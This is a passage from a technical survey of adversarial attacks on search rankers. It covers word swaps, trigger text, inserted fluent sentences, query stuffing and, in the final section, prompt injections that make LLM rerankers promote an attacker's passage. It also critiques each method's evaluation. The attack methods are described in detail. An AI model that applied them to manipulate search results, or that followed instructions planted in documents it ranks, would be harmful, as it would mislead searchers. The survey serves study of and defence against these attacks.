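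$$s(q,t) + \lambda_1 \log P(t) + \lambda_2\, n(p,t)$$

The first term is the surrogate's relevance score for the trigger. $P(t)$, the trigger's probability under a language model, rewards fluency, and $n(p,t)$ is a BERT model's estimate of whether the trigger and the passage $p$ belong together. The surrogate also guides the choice of words by comparing the trigger with the top three passages for the query.

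Liu and colleagues attacked the five lowest-ranked of 1,000 candidate passages for each of 100 queries from the TREC 2019 track. The table gives the results against MiniLM, a small cross-encoder. The last column shows the share of texts, in a sample of 50 per method, that three annotators judged normal.

| Text placed in front | Rises (%) | First 100 (%) | First 20 (%) | Average places gained | Looks normal (%) |
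|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the query | 100.0 | 89.8 | 68.4 | 945 | 10 |
| PAT | 92.2 | 15.2 | 4.6 | 373 | 70 |
| PAT without its fluency and consistency terms | 97.6 | 33.4 | 17.2 | 557 | 12 |
| HotFlip trigger from the same surrogate | 75.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12 | not tested |

HotFlip's trigger raises the rank of 75.2% of passages, but the average gain is only 12 places in a list of 1,000. PAT gains far more, though it still leaves most passages outside the first 100. Against the other target, BERT-Large, PAT raised 93.8% of passages and moved 21.6% into the first 100. The paper's introduction reports that nearly 98% of passages rose and nearly 40% reached the first 100, but in its result tables only versions of PAT without one or both of the constraints come near those figures.

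Copying the query worked much better than PAT in every column except the last. Annotators rated the copied query as more fluent than PAT's trigger (4.78 versus 4.35 out of 5), so they were presumably reacting to the mismatch between the query and the passage. At a medium setting, a spam detector flagged 80% of the passages with copied queries and 14% of PAT's. At its strictest setting, it flagged 98% and 86%, respectively.

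### Mixing words, phrases and sentences

*Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2024) describes RL-MARA, which combines PRADA's word swaps, PAT's triggers and a method that rewrites phrases of two to five words. One network marks each place in the document as suitable for a word, phrase or sentence edit, or for none. Another chooses edits one at a time until they use up a budget of 25 words.

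The networks learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries sequences of actions and receives a numerical reward. After edit $p_t$ turns document $d_{t-1}$ into $d_t$, the reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } f_s(q,d_t) < f_s(q,d_{t-1}) \\[4pt] \dfrac{f_s(q,d_t) - f_s(q,d_{t-1})}{|p_t|} + 0.2\,(\text{similarity} + \text{fluency}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Dividing by the number of words in the edit, $|p_t|$, keeps long edits from being favored merely for their length. ChatGPT rates the edited document's fluency and its similarity to the original, each from 0 to 1.

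The researchers gave all the attacks the same 25-word budget. They tested 1,000 MS MARCO queries, with up to 100 candidate documents for each. The table gives the results against a BERT reranker.

| Attack | Ranks 30–60: rises (%) | Ranks 30–60: first 10 (%) | Bottom five: rises (%) | Bottom five: first 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query terms | 100.0 | 84.3 | 89.5 | 23.6 |
| PRADA | 98.3 | 69.3 | 78.9 | 9.6 |
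| PAT | 100.0 | 78.1 | 82.3 | 18.3 |
| RL-MARA | 100.0 | 90.2 | 98.9 | 36.9 |

PRADA raised 78.9% of the bottom documents, but only 9.6% reached the first ten. Unlike PRADA and PAT, RL-MARA did better here than spamming query terms. When the researchers allowed only one kind of edit in each document, its success rate for the bottom documents fell from 36.9% to 23.9%, almost the same as for spamming query terms. Combining different kinds of edits therefore accounts for most of RL-MARA's gain over spamming.

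RL-MARA was nearly as effective on ClueWeb09-B, a collection of 50 million web pages, where 35.3% of the bottom documents reached the first ten results. The hardest target was a reranker trained to copy ChatGPT's rankings, but RL-MARA still brought 34.3% of the bottom MS MARCO documents into its first ten. Liu and colleagues report that the edited documents stayed fluent and kept their meaning in automatic and human checks.

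### Versions for dense retrievers

To make a dense retriever return a document, the attacker has to move the document's vector towards the query's. Liu, Zhang and colleagues adapted PRADA and PAT to this task in 2023, and both did worse than spamming query terms. The researchers suggest that both attacks depend on detailed matches between the words of the query and the document, which a cross-encoder computes but a dense retriever doesn't.

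Their own attack, MCARA, aims at the region where the retrieved documents lie. It trains a surrogate retriever on the ranked lists of the whole system, then uses k-means to divide the vectors of the current candidates into a few clusters with centres $v_1, \dots, v_n$. A small network turns the target document's vector into $n$ versions, $w_1, \dots, w_n$, one for each centre. The attack minimizes

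$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{\,w_i \cdot v_i/\tau}}{e^{\,w_i \cdot v_i/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\,w_i \cdot u_j/\tau}}$$

where the $u_j$ are the document's nearest neighbours outside the candidate list and $\tau$ is a constant. This pulls each version towards its centre and away from the document's old neighbours. MCARA then swaps up to 50 words per document, or 20 per passage, as PRADA does, but it takes its synonyms from the candidate documents and rejects those that make the sentence too improbable.

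*SentAttack* (July 2026) makes much larger edits. It groups the documents it has collected for the query, takes a typical document $c$ from each group, and appends it whole to the target document. It then swaps synonyms in the combined text $\tilde d$ to minimize

$$0.4\,\lVert E(\tilde d) - E(c)\rVert^2 + 0.6\,\big(1 - \cos(E(\tilde d), E(q))\big)$$

where $E$ is the surrogate's embedding. Each synonym must have a similarity of at least 0.8 to the word it replaces, but the appended text has no stated length limit.

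Both papers attacked a system in which a reranker reorders the results of coCondenser, a BERT-based retriever. The table shows how often an edited MS MARCO document entered the retriever's results. "Near" documents started at ranks 101 to 200 and "far" ones beyond rank 1,000.

| Attack | Near: first 10 (%) | Far: first 10 (%) | Far: first 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query terms | 37.8 | 15.1 | 35.8 |
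| PAT, adapted | 26.5 | 7.9 | 27.1 |
| PRADA, adapted | 28.4 | 11.2 | 33.0 |
| MCARA | 43.5 | 24.4 | 50.2 |
| SentAttack | 55.4 | 34.9 | 57.5 |

Neither paper reports a plain rank-improvement rate. On passages that started beyond rank 10,000, MCARA brought 15.3% into the first 100 and SentAttack 31.2%.

The comparison between the two is less reliable than it looks in the table. *SentAttack* reports results for 300 queries and the MCARA paper for 500, yet most of the figures for the older attacks are identical to the decimal in both papers, so *SentAttack*'s own results and the ones it copied probably come from different queries. *SentAttack* also copied one figure incorrectly, giving MCARA's success in the first 100 as 20.1% for passages that started closest to the results, while the MCARA paper gives 32.9%.

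In SentAttack's tests, appending a document alone brought 4.5% of the far documents into the top ten, swapping words alone brought in 15.6%, and the full attack brought in 34.9%.

### How good the imitation must be

Papers usually justify their surrogates by showing that they rank about as well as the target. The MCARA surrogate, for example, scored 38.6 on a standard measure of ranking quality, and its target scored 41.7. But two models can score equally well and still rank documents differently, so the overlap between their results is better evidence of imitation. The surrogate that PAT used against MiniLM shared 77% of its top ten results with MiniLM.

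In PAT's tests, triggers were less effective when the surrogate didn't imitate the target model. Triggers built on an imitation of BERT-Large, which shared 68% of its first ten results with MiniLM, brought 6.0% of passages into MiniLM's first 100, compared with 15.2% for the matching surrogate. A BERT ranker trained on MS MARCO's relevance labels, rather than to imitate MiniLM, did even worse as a surrogate, bringing 2.4% of passages into the first 50, compared with 10.2% for the matching surrogate. When an imitation of MiniLM was used to attack BERT-Large, the drop was much smaller, with 19.4% of passages reaching the first 100, compared with 21.6%. But only 47.2% of passages rose at all in that test, compared with 93.8% for the matching surrogate, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

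Overlap among the top results is still an incomplete test of a surrogate, because the attacked documents rank much lower. PAT's surrogate was trained mostly on the first 25 results for each query, while the attacked passages came from the last five of 1,000. The surrogate therefore has to predict how the target will respond to edits in text that the surrogate has rarely or never seen.

Imitation has worked well in tests on dense retrievers. On a mixture of near and far documents, giving MCARA the target itself instead of a surrogate raised its top-ten success rate only from 31.2% to 33.3%, and the same change raised SentAttack's from 35.2% to 38.8%. The conditions were favourable, since the surrogates were BERT models like the target and could learn from queries in the same dataset.

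*SentAttack* also offers a proof that gains on the surrogate carry over to the target. It assumes that the two models' vectors for the same text are never more than $\delta$ apart. For vectors of length 1, the similarity between a query and a document then differs by at most $2\delta$ between the models. The gain from an edit is a difference of two similarities, so up to $4\delta$ of it could disappear on the target, although the paper subtracts only $2\delta$. The assumption is also doubtful. Rotating all of a model's vectors by the same angle leaves its similarities and rankings unchanged but can make $\delta$ large, and training a surrogate only on rankings does not push its vectors toward the target's orientation.

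### Do the edits preserve meaning and relevance?

PRADA's documents scored 95.2% for similarity to their originals, but this measure is lenient, since even documents with a run of words overwritten by query terms scored 87.9%. Human judges rated PRADA's documents less favourably, giving them an average of 1.37 on a scale where 2 means the edited document agrees completely with the original and 1 means a reader can still understand the original information.

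In the paper's own example, PRADA moved a page about Japan's system of government from rank 60 to 35. Replacing "today" with "currently" did no harm, but other edits turned "Canada" into "canadian" and changed the pronoun for the constitution from "it" to "he". PRADA's synonym list is based on comparing words without their context, so it can't rule out such errors.

In one SentAttack example, the query was about the president of Hillsborough Community College, and the target passage explained the meaning of "plaza" in Hindi. SentAttack appended a dictionary entry for "linger", which moved the passage from rank 8,067 to 243. It then replaced "Hindi" with "Minneapolis" in one place and with other unrelated words elsewhere, and the passage rose to first. Neither the appended text nor the replacements had anything to do with the college. In another example, the appended text moved a passage from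 rank 1,025 to 2, but the word substitutions then pushed it back to 18. The paper states that its attacker doesn't need to hide the changes, so these edits fit its aim, but its "synonym substitution" step also inserts words that aren't synonyms.

Ratings of naturalness also vary between studies. Annotators in the PRADA study judged 85% of its documents unaltered, while those in the MCARA study judged 62% unaltered for PRADA, 76% for PAT, 82% for MCARA and 85% for the original documents. The MCARA study had five annotators and 32 documents per method, and it used a version of PRADA adapted to dense retrievers. The SentAttack study used GPT-4o-mini to rate fluency, and SentAttack scored 3.77 out of 5. The paper compares this with 3.81 for MCARA, the same score human annotators gave MCARA in 2023, so it may be comparing a model's rating with a human one.

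The annotators for PRADA, PAT and MCARA judged whether a text was fluent or looked altered, and PRADA's also compared it with the original, but none judged whether it was relevant to the query. Some of the successes are therefore hard to interpret, because MS MARCO usually marks only one document per query as relevant, and a document that PRADA lifted from rank 30 may also have been a good answer. If a page about affordable flights rises after the attacker changes "affordable" to "cheap", the ranker is too sensitive to word choice, but the searcher may be no worse off. The harm is clearer when the document starts near the bottom of the list, as in the PAT tests and the harder RL-MARA tests. In those tests, the synonym attack PRADA brought fewer than one in ten documents into the top ten results.

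## Inserting fluent text to raise a document's rank

Synonym swaps like PRADA's tend to damage a document's grammar, and they rarely move a document from the bottom of the ranking into the top ten. Another kind of attack leaves the original text unchanged and adds a readable sentence that links it to the query. This suits an attacker who needs to keep the original message word for word, such as an advertiser. The published attacks differ mainly in how they generate the sentence, but all of them generate many candidates and use a ranking model to choose one.

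### IDEM

Chen, He and colleagues introduced IDEM in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (2023). It gets its sentences from BART, an older language model that can fill gaps in a text. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *EMPRA*, describe the steps:

1. Give BART the query and the target document, and have it write 500 sentences that connect the two, each about a dozen words at most.
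2. Score the candidates for relevance with a ranking model and for fluency with a language model.
3. Insert the sentence with the best balance of the two into the document.

In one test, the query was whether anyone can take prenatal vitamins. The target passage, initially ranked 91st, tells patients to inform their doctor about supplements and notes that women need more of certain nutrients during pregnancy. IDEM added a sentence at the start claiming that pregnant women can take these vitamins but children can't, and the passage rose to second place.

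### EMPRA

EMPRA, the attack that Bigdeli and colleagues propose, starts from the document's own sentences and shifts their meaning towards the query. The attacker needs the query, the target document, the document that currently ranks first, an embedding model and a ranking model. The attack then works like this:

1. Embed one sentence of the target document, and choose an *anchor* to move it towards. The anchor is the query, the top document, or the sentence in the top document most similar to the target sentence.
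2. Move the sentence's vector towards the anchor's vector in 25 small steps.
3. Turn the resulting vector back into text.
4. Repeat this for every sentence and anchor, try each new text at every sentence boundary, and keep the version with the best score.

If $s$ is the sentence's vector and $a$ the anchor's, each step in the second stage is

$$s \leftarrow s + 0.1\cdot \text{clip}\big(\nabla_s \cos(s,a),\ -0.01,\ 0.01\big)$$

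The clip function limits every entry of the gradient to between −0.01 and 0.01, so one step changes each entry of $s$ by at most 0.001, and 25 steps by at most 0.025. This still allows a large change overall, because changing every entry of a 768-entry vector of length 1 by 0.025 moves it a distance of about 0.69. The paper describes 0.01 as the limit on an entry's total change, but the formula as printed allows 0.025.

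Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) describe the third stage in the journal version of *EMPRA*. A network generates a draft of the text, then revises it repeatedly. For each revision, the attack embeds the current draft and subtracts its vector from the target vector, and the network uses the difference to generate a better draft.

The attack chooses among the finished versions by averaging two scores: a ranking model's estimate of relevance to the query, and a BERT model's estimate of whether the new text and its neighbours belong together. A passage of four sentences yields 12 new texts, each of which can go in five places, so the attacker compares 60 versions. For the vitamin query, the winning sentence stated that anyone can take a prenatal vitamin during pregnancy to get more of the nutrients, and the passage rose to first place.

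### What the 96% depends on

Bigdeli and colleagues report that EMPRA moves almost 96% of documents from ranks 51 to 100 into the top ten. They attacked a MiniLM cross-encoder that reranked the first 1,000 BM25 results for each of 1,000 MS MARCO queries. For each query, they edited five documents from ranks 51 to 100 and the five ranked last.

The table gives the percentage of edited documents that reached the top ten. In the "imitation" columns, the attacker used a surrogate trained on MiniLM's rankings for 6,837 queries. In the "public" columns, the attacker used a BERT ranker trained on Natural Questions, with no information from the target. Brittle-BERT adds up to 12 gradient-optimized tokens to the start of the document.

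| Attack | Ranks 51–100, imitation | Ranks 51–100, public | Bottom five, imitation | Bottom five, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAT | 30.6 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Brittle-BERT | 81.3 | 43.4 | 61.5 | 17.7 |
| IDEM | 87.4 | 65.3 | 54.3 | 29.1 |
| EMPRA | 95.6 | 74.3 | 64.9 | 35.1 |

Two simpler attacks used no ranking model. Copying the query to the front of the document moved 86.9% of documents in the higher group and 47.8% of those in the bottom group into the top ten. Asking GPT-4 to rewrite the document to rank high moved 65.0% and 28.7% into the top ten, respectively.

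The paper calls EMPRA "surrogate-agnostic" because it generates sentences without a surrogate. It still needs a ranking model to choose among them, and the 95.6% result used a close imitation of the target. The figure fell to 83.1% with an imitation trained on only 200 queries, and ranged from 74.3% to 85.2% with four public rankers. EMPRA therefore did slightly worse than copying the query when it lacked a good imitation.

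An attacker would also have trouble knowing which public ranker to use. The one that ranked MS MARCO passages best gave the lowest attack success rate, and the one that ranked them worst gave 84.4%.

The main argument for EMPRA over query stuffing is therefore that its edits are harder to notice, but the human evidence for this is weak. Two annotators judged 32 documents per attack. They found 59% of EMPRA's documents natural, compared with 63% of IDEM's, 50% of those with a copied query, and only 50% of the unedited originals. Their fluency ratings for EMPRA's documents agreed barely more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement).

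### CRAFT

IDEM and EMPRA start a new search for every document. CRAFT, which Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues built in three stages (*Led to Mislead*, May 2026), instead trains a large language model to write the sentence to insert.

The first stage produces training examples. Qwen3-32B, an open language model, receives the query, the target document and the five top-ranked documents, and writes candidate sentences. The attack inserts each sentence at different positions in the target document and checks where the target ranker places the edited version. If no version reaches the top ten, the attack returns the best attempts to the model, which tries again, up to five times. Each sentence must include at least five key terms from the query and the top documents, or close equivalents, without repeating the query or answering it directly.

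Bigdeli and colleagues ran this on 1,000 MS MARCO queries, with ten documents per query. They kept an example only if it moved a document from ranks 51 to 100 into the first ten, or from the bottom five into the first 50. This left 5,580 examples from 875 queries, and they used 800 of those queries for training.

In the second stage, a language model learns to reproduce the successful sentences. The third stage uses *direct preference optimization*, a method for training a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The model writes several sentences for the same document. The sentence that achieves the best rank within the first ten becomes $s^+$, and the one that comes closest without getting in becomes $s^-$. If $\pi(s)$ is the probability that the model assigns to a sentence, the paper gives the loss as

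$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \pi(s^+) - \log \pi(s^-)\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model gives the better sentence a log-probability of −20 and the worse one −18. The loss is then 0.80. If training reverses the two values, it falls to 0.60.

For the version of CRAFT based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this last stage raised top-ten success from 25.6% to 44.5% for documents from ranks 51 to 100, and from 9.2% to 22.2% for the bottom five.

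The main target was again the MiniLM cross-encoder, which had also supplied the training feedback. The table compares top-ten success rates in percent. AttChain is an earlier attack in which a language model rewrites parts of the document step by step, getting feedback from a ranker after each change.

| Attack | MS MARCO, ranks 51–100 | MS MARCO, bottom five | TREC 2019, ranks 51–100 | TREC 2019, bottom five |
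|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEM | 32.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 | 26.2 |
| AttChain | 34.5 | 12.2 | 64.8 | 35.0 |
| EMPRA | 43.5 | 10.7 | 78.7 | 44.2 |
| CRAFT (QwQ-32B) | 37.0 | 15.3 | 76.1 | 52.0 |
| CRAFT (Llama 70B) | 44.5 | 22.2 | 79.5 | 56.9 |

EMPRA's 43.5% on MS MARCO is less than half the 95.6% reported in its own paper for the same target. The choice of test queries probably explains much of the gap. For 125 of the 200 MS MARCO test queries, CRAFT's first stage had failed to promote any of the ten documents far enough. Such queries made up only an eighth of the original sample. The 200 TREC queries were not filtered this way, and EMPRA's 78.7% on them is within the range its own paper reports for public rankers.

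CRAFT's advantage is also largest on the harder documents. For documents ranked 51 to 100, it beat EMPRA by about one percentage point on MS MARCO and on the 2019 and 2020 TREC queries, and the paper doesn't mark these differences as statistically significant. For the bottom five documents, it beat the best earlier attack by about ten points on each dataset. CRAFT added about 20 tokens per document, compared with about 30 for EMPRA and 12 for IDEM. It also worked on several rankers not used in its training.

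According to the paper, the trained model needs no further access to the target. However, the published algorithm inserts several generated sentences at each position, runs a ranking model on every version and keeps the best. If that ranking model is the target, the attacker must still query it for every document. If it is a substitute, the attack's success could depend on how well it imitates the target, as EMPRA's does.

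### Random sentences and copied queries

In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) study a cruder form of insertion that uses no optimization. They copy the query into unrelated passages. They also insert a random sentence into a passage that already ranks first, as an attacker might do to spread a message through a trusted page.

The tests covered five dense retrievers, four rerankers and two *LLM relevance judges*, language models that rate passages in place of human assessors. The judges scored passages from 0 to 3. A 3 means the passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer, and a 2 means the answer is somewhat unclear or hidden among other material.

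The table shows success rates, in percent, on the TREC 2019 and 2020 queries. An attack on a retriever or reranker succeeds if the edited passage ranks in the top five. Retrievers ranked the passage against the whole MS MARCO collection, and rerankers ranked it against 100 BM25 results. An attack on one of the two judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1, succeeds if the judge rates the passage at least 2. "Scrambled words" are random words in random order. The copied queries all appeared at the start of the passage.

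| Model | Query once, random passage | Query three times, random passage | Query three times, scrambled words | Random sentence at start of relevant passage | Random sentence at end of relevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 1.6 | 42.9 | 74.6 | 34.2 | 59.6 |
| BGE-large | 1.4 | 34.0 | 73.4 | 56.3 | 76.3 |
| E5 | 0.0 | 46.8 | 53.4 | 66.4 | 83.7 |
| E5, unsupervised | 18.4 | 37.5 | 72.2 | 33.2 | 53.8 |
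| Arctic | 4.3 | 42.5 | 63.3 | 56.1 | 83.9 |
| MiniLM | 36.9 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 62.5 | 92.6 |
| MonoT5-base | 26.6 | 61.2 | 65.6 | 57.3 | 96.9 |
| MonoT5-large | 25.6 | 57.1 | 72.8 | 42.1 | 88.0 |
| RankT5-base | 8.5 | 42.5 | 51.8 | 74.4 | 97.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.9 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 59.5 | 59.8 |

Query stuffing works much better when the query is repeated. Adding one copy of the query to a random passage rarely lifted the passage into a retriever's top five results, while adding three copies did so for a third to almost half of the passages. Adding only the query's keywords worked less well than adding the whole query.

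Most models also give more weight to the beginning of a passage. MonoT5-base ranked 26.6% of random passages in the top five when one copy of the query was added at the start, 15.3% when it was in the middle and 3.7% when it was at the end. However, the unsupervised version of E5 was more vulnerable to a copy at the end, and RankT5 to one in the middle.

CRAFT's training data show a similar pattern but are weaker evidence. Among documents initially ranked 51 to 100, 72.9% of those whose best insertion point was the start reached the top ten, compared with 22.4% of those whose best point came after four or more sentences. Bigdeli and colleagues kept only the best position for each document, so the two groups contain different documents, and those in the second may have been harder to promote.

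The pattern reverses for random sentences, because a sentence added at the end leaves the relevant text in front. Adding a second random sentence usually lowered the passage's rank further. On RankT5, for example, the share of passages that stayed in the top five fell from 74.4% to 55.9%. Hateful sentences did not consistently lower a passage's rank more than random ones. On BGE-large, 79.4% of passages stayed in the top five with hateful sentences, compared with 56.3% with random ones.

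Copying the query into a passage works much better when the passage is already close to the query's subject. Tamber and Lin added one copy of the query to the front of passages that ranked fifth. This lifted 54.6% of them to first place on BGE-large and 71.1% on MonoT5-large. The same edit put a random passage first in fewer than 5% of cases on either model.

Random passages are easier to promote when the queries are statements. In SciFact, each query is a scientific claim that the system should find evidence for. Inserting one copy of the claim into random passages made MonoT5-large rank 85.2% of them first, even though repeating a claim provides no evidence for it.

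### Has the promoted document become relevant?

If the inserted sentence answers the query, a higher rank may be correct, because the attacker has improved the page. In the vitamin example, the original passage never addressed who can take the vitamins, but EMPRA's sentence does. A ranker that puts the new version first has found a passage with an answer, but that answer may or may not be good medical advice. Rankers are trained to score relevance, and this training doesn't check whether claims are true.

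CRAFT's rule against direct answers is meant to stop users and automatic filters from spotting the edit. The rule would also prevent the edit from adding an answer to the document, but some of CRAFT's sentences break it. For a query asking what oxycodone is, CRAFT inserted a sentence describing the drug as a prescribed opioid. For a query asking which county Toledo, Ohio, is in, it inserted a sentence mentioning Lucas County, the correct answer. Neither edit raised its document as far as the attacker wanted, so the ranker may have ranked these two passages too low after the edits made them more relevant.

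Another CRAFT example is much clearer evidence of a ranking error. The query is about how to fill out an income tax return, and the target passage is about the tax status of people employed by a religious congregation. CRAFT added a sentence about how the process involves checking each section carefully. The passage rose from 72nd place to fourth, although the added sentence gives the reader almost no information.

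Neither the EMPRA paper nor the CRAFT paper reports how often each kind of case occurs, because neither study had people judge relevance. EMPRA's annotators saw the query, but according to the instructions in the journal version, they judged whether the document looked natural and trustworthy for that query and how fluent it was, not whether it answered the query. The CRAFT paper relies on automatic measures of grammar, fluency and similarity to the original. High similarity doesn't rule out a change in relevance, since a passage can keep all of its old content and gain an answer.

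Tamber and Lin come closer to a separate test because they control what the passage contains. A passage of scrambled words with the query in front cannot answer anything, so ranking one in the top five is always a mistake. With three copies of the query, this happened in 48% to 75% of cases, depending on the retriever or reranker. GPT-4o rated none of these passages 2 or higher, which confirms that a capable model can recognize them as irrelevant. However, the test covers only copied queries, so it provides little evidence about how many of the fluent sentences from IDEM, EMPRA or CRAFT make a document more useful.

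The results for random sentences are harder to count as failures. A relevant passage with one stray sentence still contains its answer, and the rating scale allows a 2 for an answer hidden among other material, so most of GPT-4o's 97.9% could be correct. GPT-4o also gave 53.2% of these passages a 3, which is more telling because the scale reserves that score for passages dedicated to the query. With 200-word passages that GPT-4o had written itself, the figure reached 100%. Retrievers and rerankers that keep such a passage in the first five may also be ranking it correctly, and the danger is in the message it contains.

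Based on these ratings, an LLM judge is a cheap but unreliable way to check whether promoted documents have become relevant. Alaofi and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that such judges often overrate passages containing the query's words. A better test would have people rate the original and edited versions of each document without knowing which is which. An attack would then count as successful only if the document's rank rose and its relevance rating did not.

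## Attacks on rerankers built from large language models

An LLM reranker gets its task from a prompt that also contains the documents, so anyone who writes a document writes part of the text from which the model takes its instructions. A cross-encoder's input contains no ranking request for a document to contradict, because training fixes its task.

Common setups do little to separate instructions from passages. RankGPT, a listwise reranker, receives the passages in the same user role as the request to rank them, according to the template reprinted in *FRESCO* (2026). *Project Greenhouse* (2026) joins the instructions, query and passages into a single user message for a reranker built on GPT-6.1 Sol. *Re3Rank* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Sol all 50 candidates in one call.

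Attackers can exploit these rerankers in two ways. In *prompt injection*, the attacker puts an instruction to the ranker in the document. In *token optimization*, the attacker searches for a short text that raises the document's position, usually trying to keep the text natural. The search resembles gradient attacks on retrievers, and the text it finds is sometimes itself an instruction.

### Changing the task or the criterion

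Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Blind Spot*, tested two kinds of injection. Task-changing injections tell the model to stop comparing relevance and do a simpler task whose answer is always the attacker's passage. Criterion-changing injections keep the task but redefine relevance so that the attacker's passage fits best.

The task-changing instruction has to request an answer in the system's output format, so the attacker must know whether the ranker compares pairs, sets or lists. The attacker doesn't need to know this to use the criterion-changing instruction. Both instructions use fixed wording, so the attacker doesn't need gradients, a surrogate model or a separate search for each document.

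On the TREC 2019 and 2020 queries, the criterion-changing attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini in every ranking format. The task-changing attack succeeded at least 97% of the time against these two models on pairs and sets, but only 58% to 79% on lists. Qian and colleagues concluded that stronger models are more vulnerable.

### The reproduction

In February 2026, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, reran the study and extended it to more models. Their test works like this:

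1. Use the TREC relevance labels to build 4,096 test cases for each combination of model, attack, ranking format and query set. A pair contains two passages with different labels, and the ranker sees it in both orders. A set or list contains four passages drawn from different relevance levels and shuffled.
2. Run the ranker without an attack and record which passage it prefers.
3. Pick one of the passages it did not prefer, insert the instruction at the front or back, and run the ranker again on the same candidates.
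4. Count a success if the ranker now chooses that passage or, for lists, puts it first.

An attack can therefore succeed by beating one to three competitors, far fewer than the 20 to 100 candidates in a typical reranking job. The attacked passage can also be more relevant than the one it displaces, if the ranker picked the wrong passage in the clean run. The appendix to the original study describes a stricter setup that always attacks a passage with a lower relevance label.

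The table shows Yin and colleagues' success rates, in percent, on the 2019 queries with the instruction at the end of the passage. It leaves out the task-changing attack on lists because the original prompt contained an error. Yin and colleagues corrected the prompt after consulting the original authors, but its wording no longer matched the prompts for pairs and sets.

| Model | Pairs, task | Pairs, criterion | Sets, task | Sets, criterion | Lists, criterion |
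|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.9 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 36.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6 | 3.3 | 73.0 | 70.6 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7 | 8.0 | 87.2 | 83.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0 | 98.2 | 88.9 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9 | 95.4 | 90.0 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.6 | 3.9 | 8.2 | 0.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.2 | 38.2 | 56.0 | 39.0 | 29.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.5 | 91.6 | 94.2 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
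| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1 | 70.9 | 94.9 | 90.5 | 99.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Flan-T5-Large (0.8B) | 4.3 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 6.5 | no valid output |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4.4 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 5.3 | no valid output |

For pairs and sets, these rates differ from the original ones by less than six percentage points on average, but some individual results differ much more. On Qwen3-8B, the rate for the criterion-changing attack rose from 61.7% to 83.8% on sets and fell from 26.8% to 8.0% on pairs. Yin and colleagues suspect that small differences in the software environment caused these discrepancies.

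Ranking format matters most for the smaller models. With Qwen3-1.7B, the criterion-changing attack succeeded on 70.6% of sets but only 18.1% of lists and 3.3% of pairs. On the two strongest models, it succeeded almost every time in every format.

### Counting only valid outputs

The success rates exclude model answers that were not a usable choice or ordering. This makes little difference for pairs, where every answer was valid, but it can matter a great deal for lists. In the original study, the task-changing attack on lists had a success rate of 94.9% on Gemma-3-27B, based on 243 successes in 256 valid answers. If the study ran the usual 4,096 lists, the attack put the passage first in 5.9% of them. The 256 answers were weak evidence for the original rate, but the reproduction found a similar rate, 92.8%, from 3,815 valid answers.

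Even with the corrected prompt, Llama-3.3-70B gave a valid answer for only 2,919 of the 4,096 lists. The attack succeeded in 54.6% of those, or 38.9% of all lists. The first figure is more useful if the search system asks the model again after an invalid answer, because the attack then gets another chance. If the system instead falls back on the first-stage order, the attack has failed to promote the passage, and the second figure is more useful.

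### Front or back

Qian and colleagues found that, in pairwise comparisons, the criterion-changing attack succeeded against Qwen3-32B 95.1% of the time with the instruction at the back of the passage and 58.8% with it at the front. Yin and colleagues found almost the same drop, from 95.4% to 57.9%. These results are an exception to Qian and colleagues' description of the weakness as independent of where the instruction appears.

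For most other models, placement made little difference on pairs. On sets, placing the attack at the back usually worked better, by about 20 points for the criterion-changing attack on most Qwen3 models and by 10 to 20 points for the task-changing attack on Gemma-3.

Passage length may also affect how well the attacks work. Yin and colleagues also tested four collections from BEIR, and the attacks worked best on DBpedia, whose texts average 50 words. They worked better on TREC-COVID (161 words) than on Touché-2020 (292 words), possibly because an instruction makes up a smaller share of a longer text. SciFact is an exception, since its texts are shorter than Touché-2020's but were harder to promote. Yin and colleagues attribute this to SciFact's relevance labels, which have only two levels.

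### Damage to a full ranking

Yin and colleagues also attacked a complete reranking run, because changing one choice among four passages doesn't show what happens to a ranked list. The models reordered the top 100 BM25 results by repeatedly choosing the best of four, and every candidate labelled irrelevant contained the instruction.

Average nDCG@10 across 15 models and all attack versions fell from 65.8% to 29.5%. With the task-changing instruction at the back, Llama-3.3-70B fell from 72.9% to 7.4%. BM25 alone scored 50.6%, so search would have been much better without the reranker. Back placement did more damage than front placement on 14 of the 15 models.

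Yin and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models lose more performance under attack, but this is partly because better rankers start from higher scores. With the task-changing attack placed at the back, Qwen3-0.6B fell from 55.0% to 14.8% and Qwen3-32B from 71.6% to 16.0%, so both ended up at about the same level. Under the criterion-changing attack, the larger model ended up worse, at 18.5% compared with 31.1% for the smaller one.

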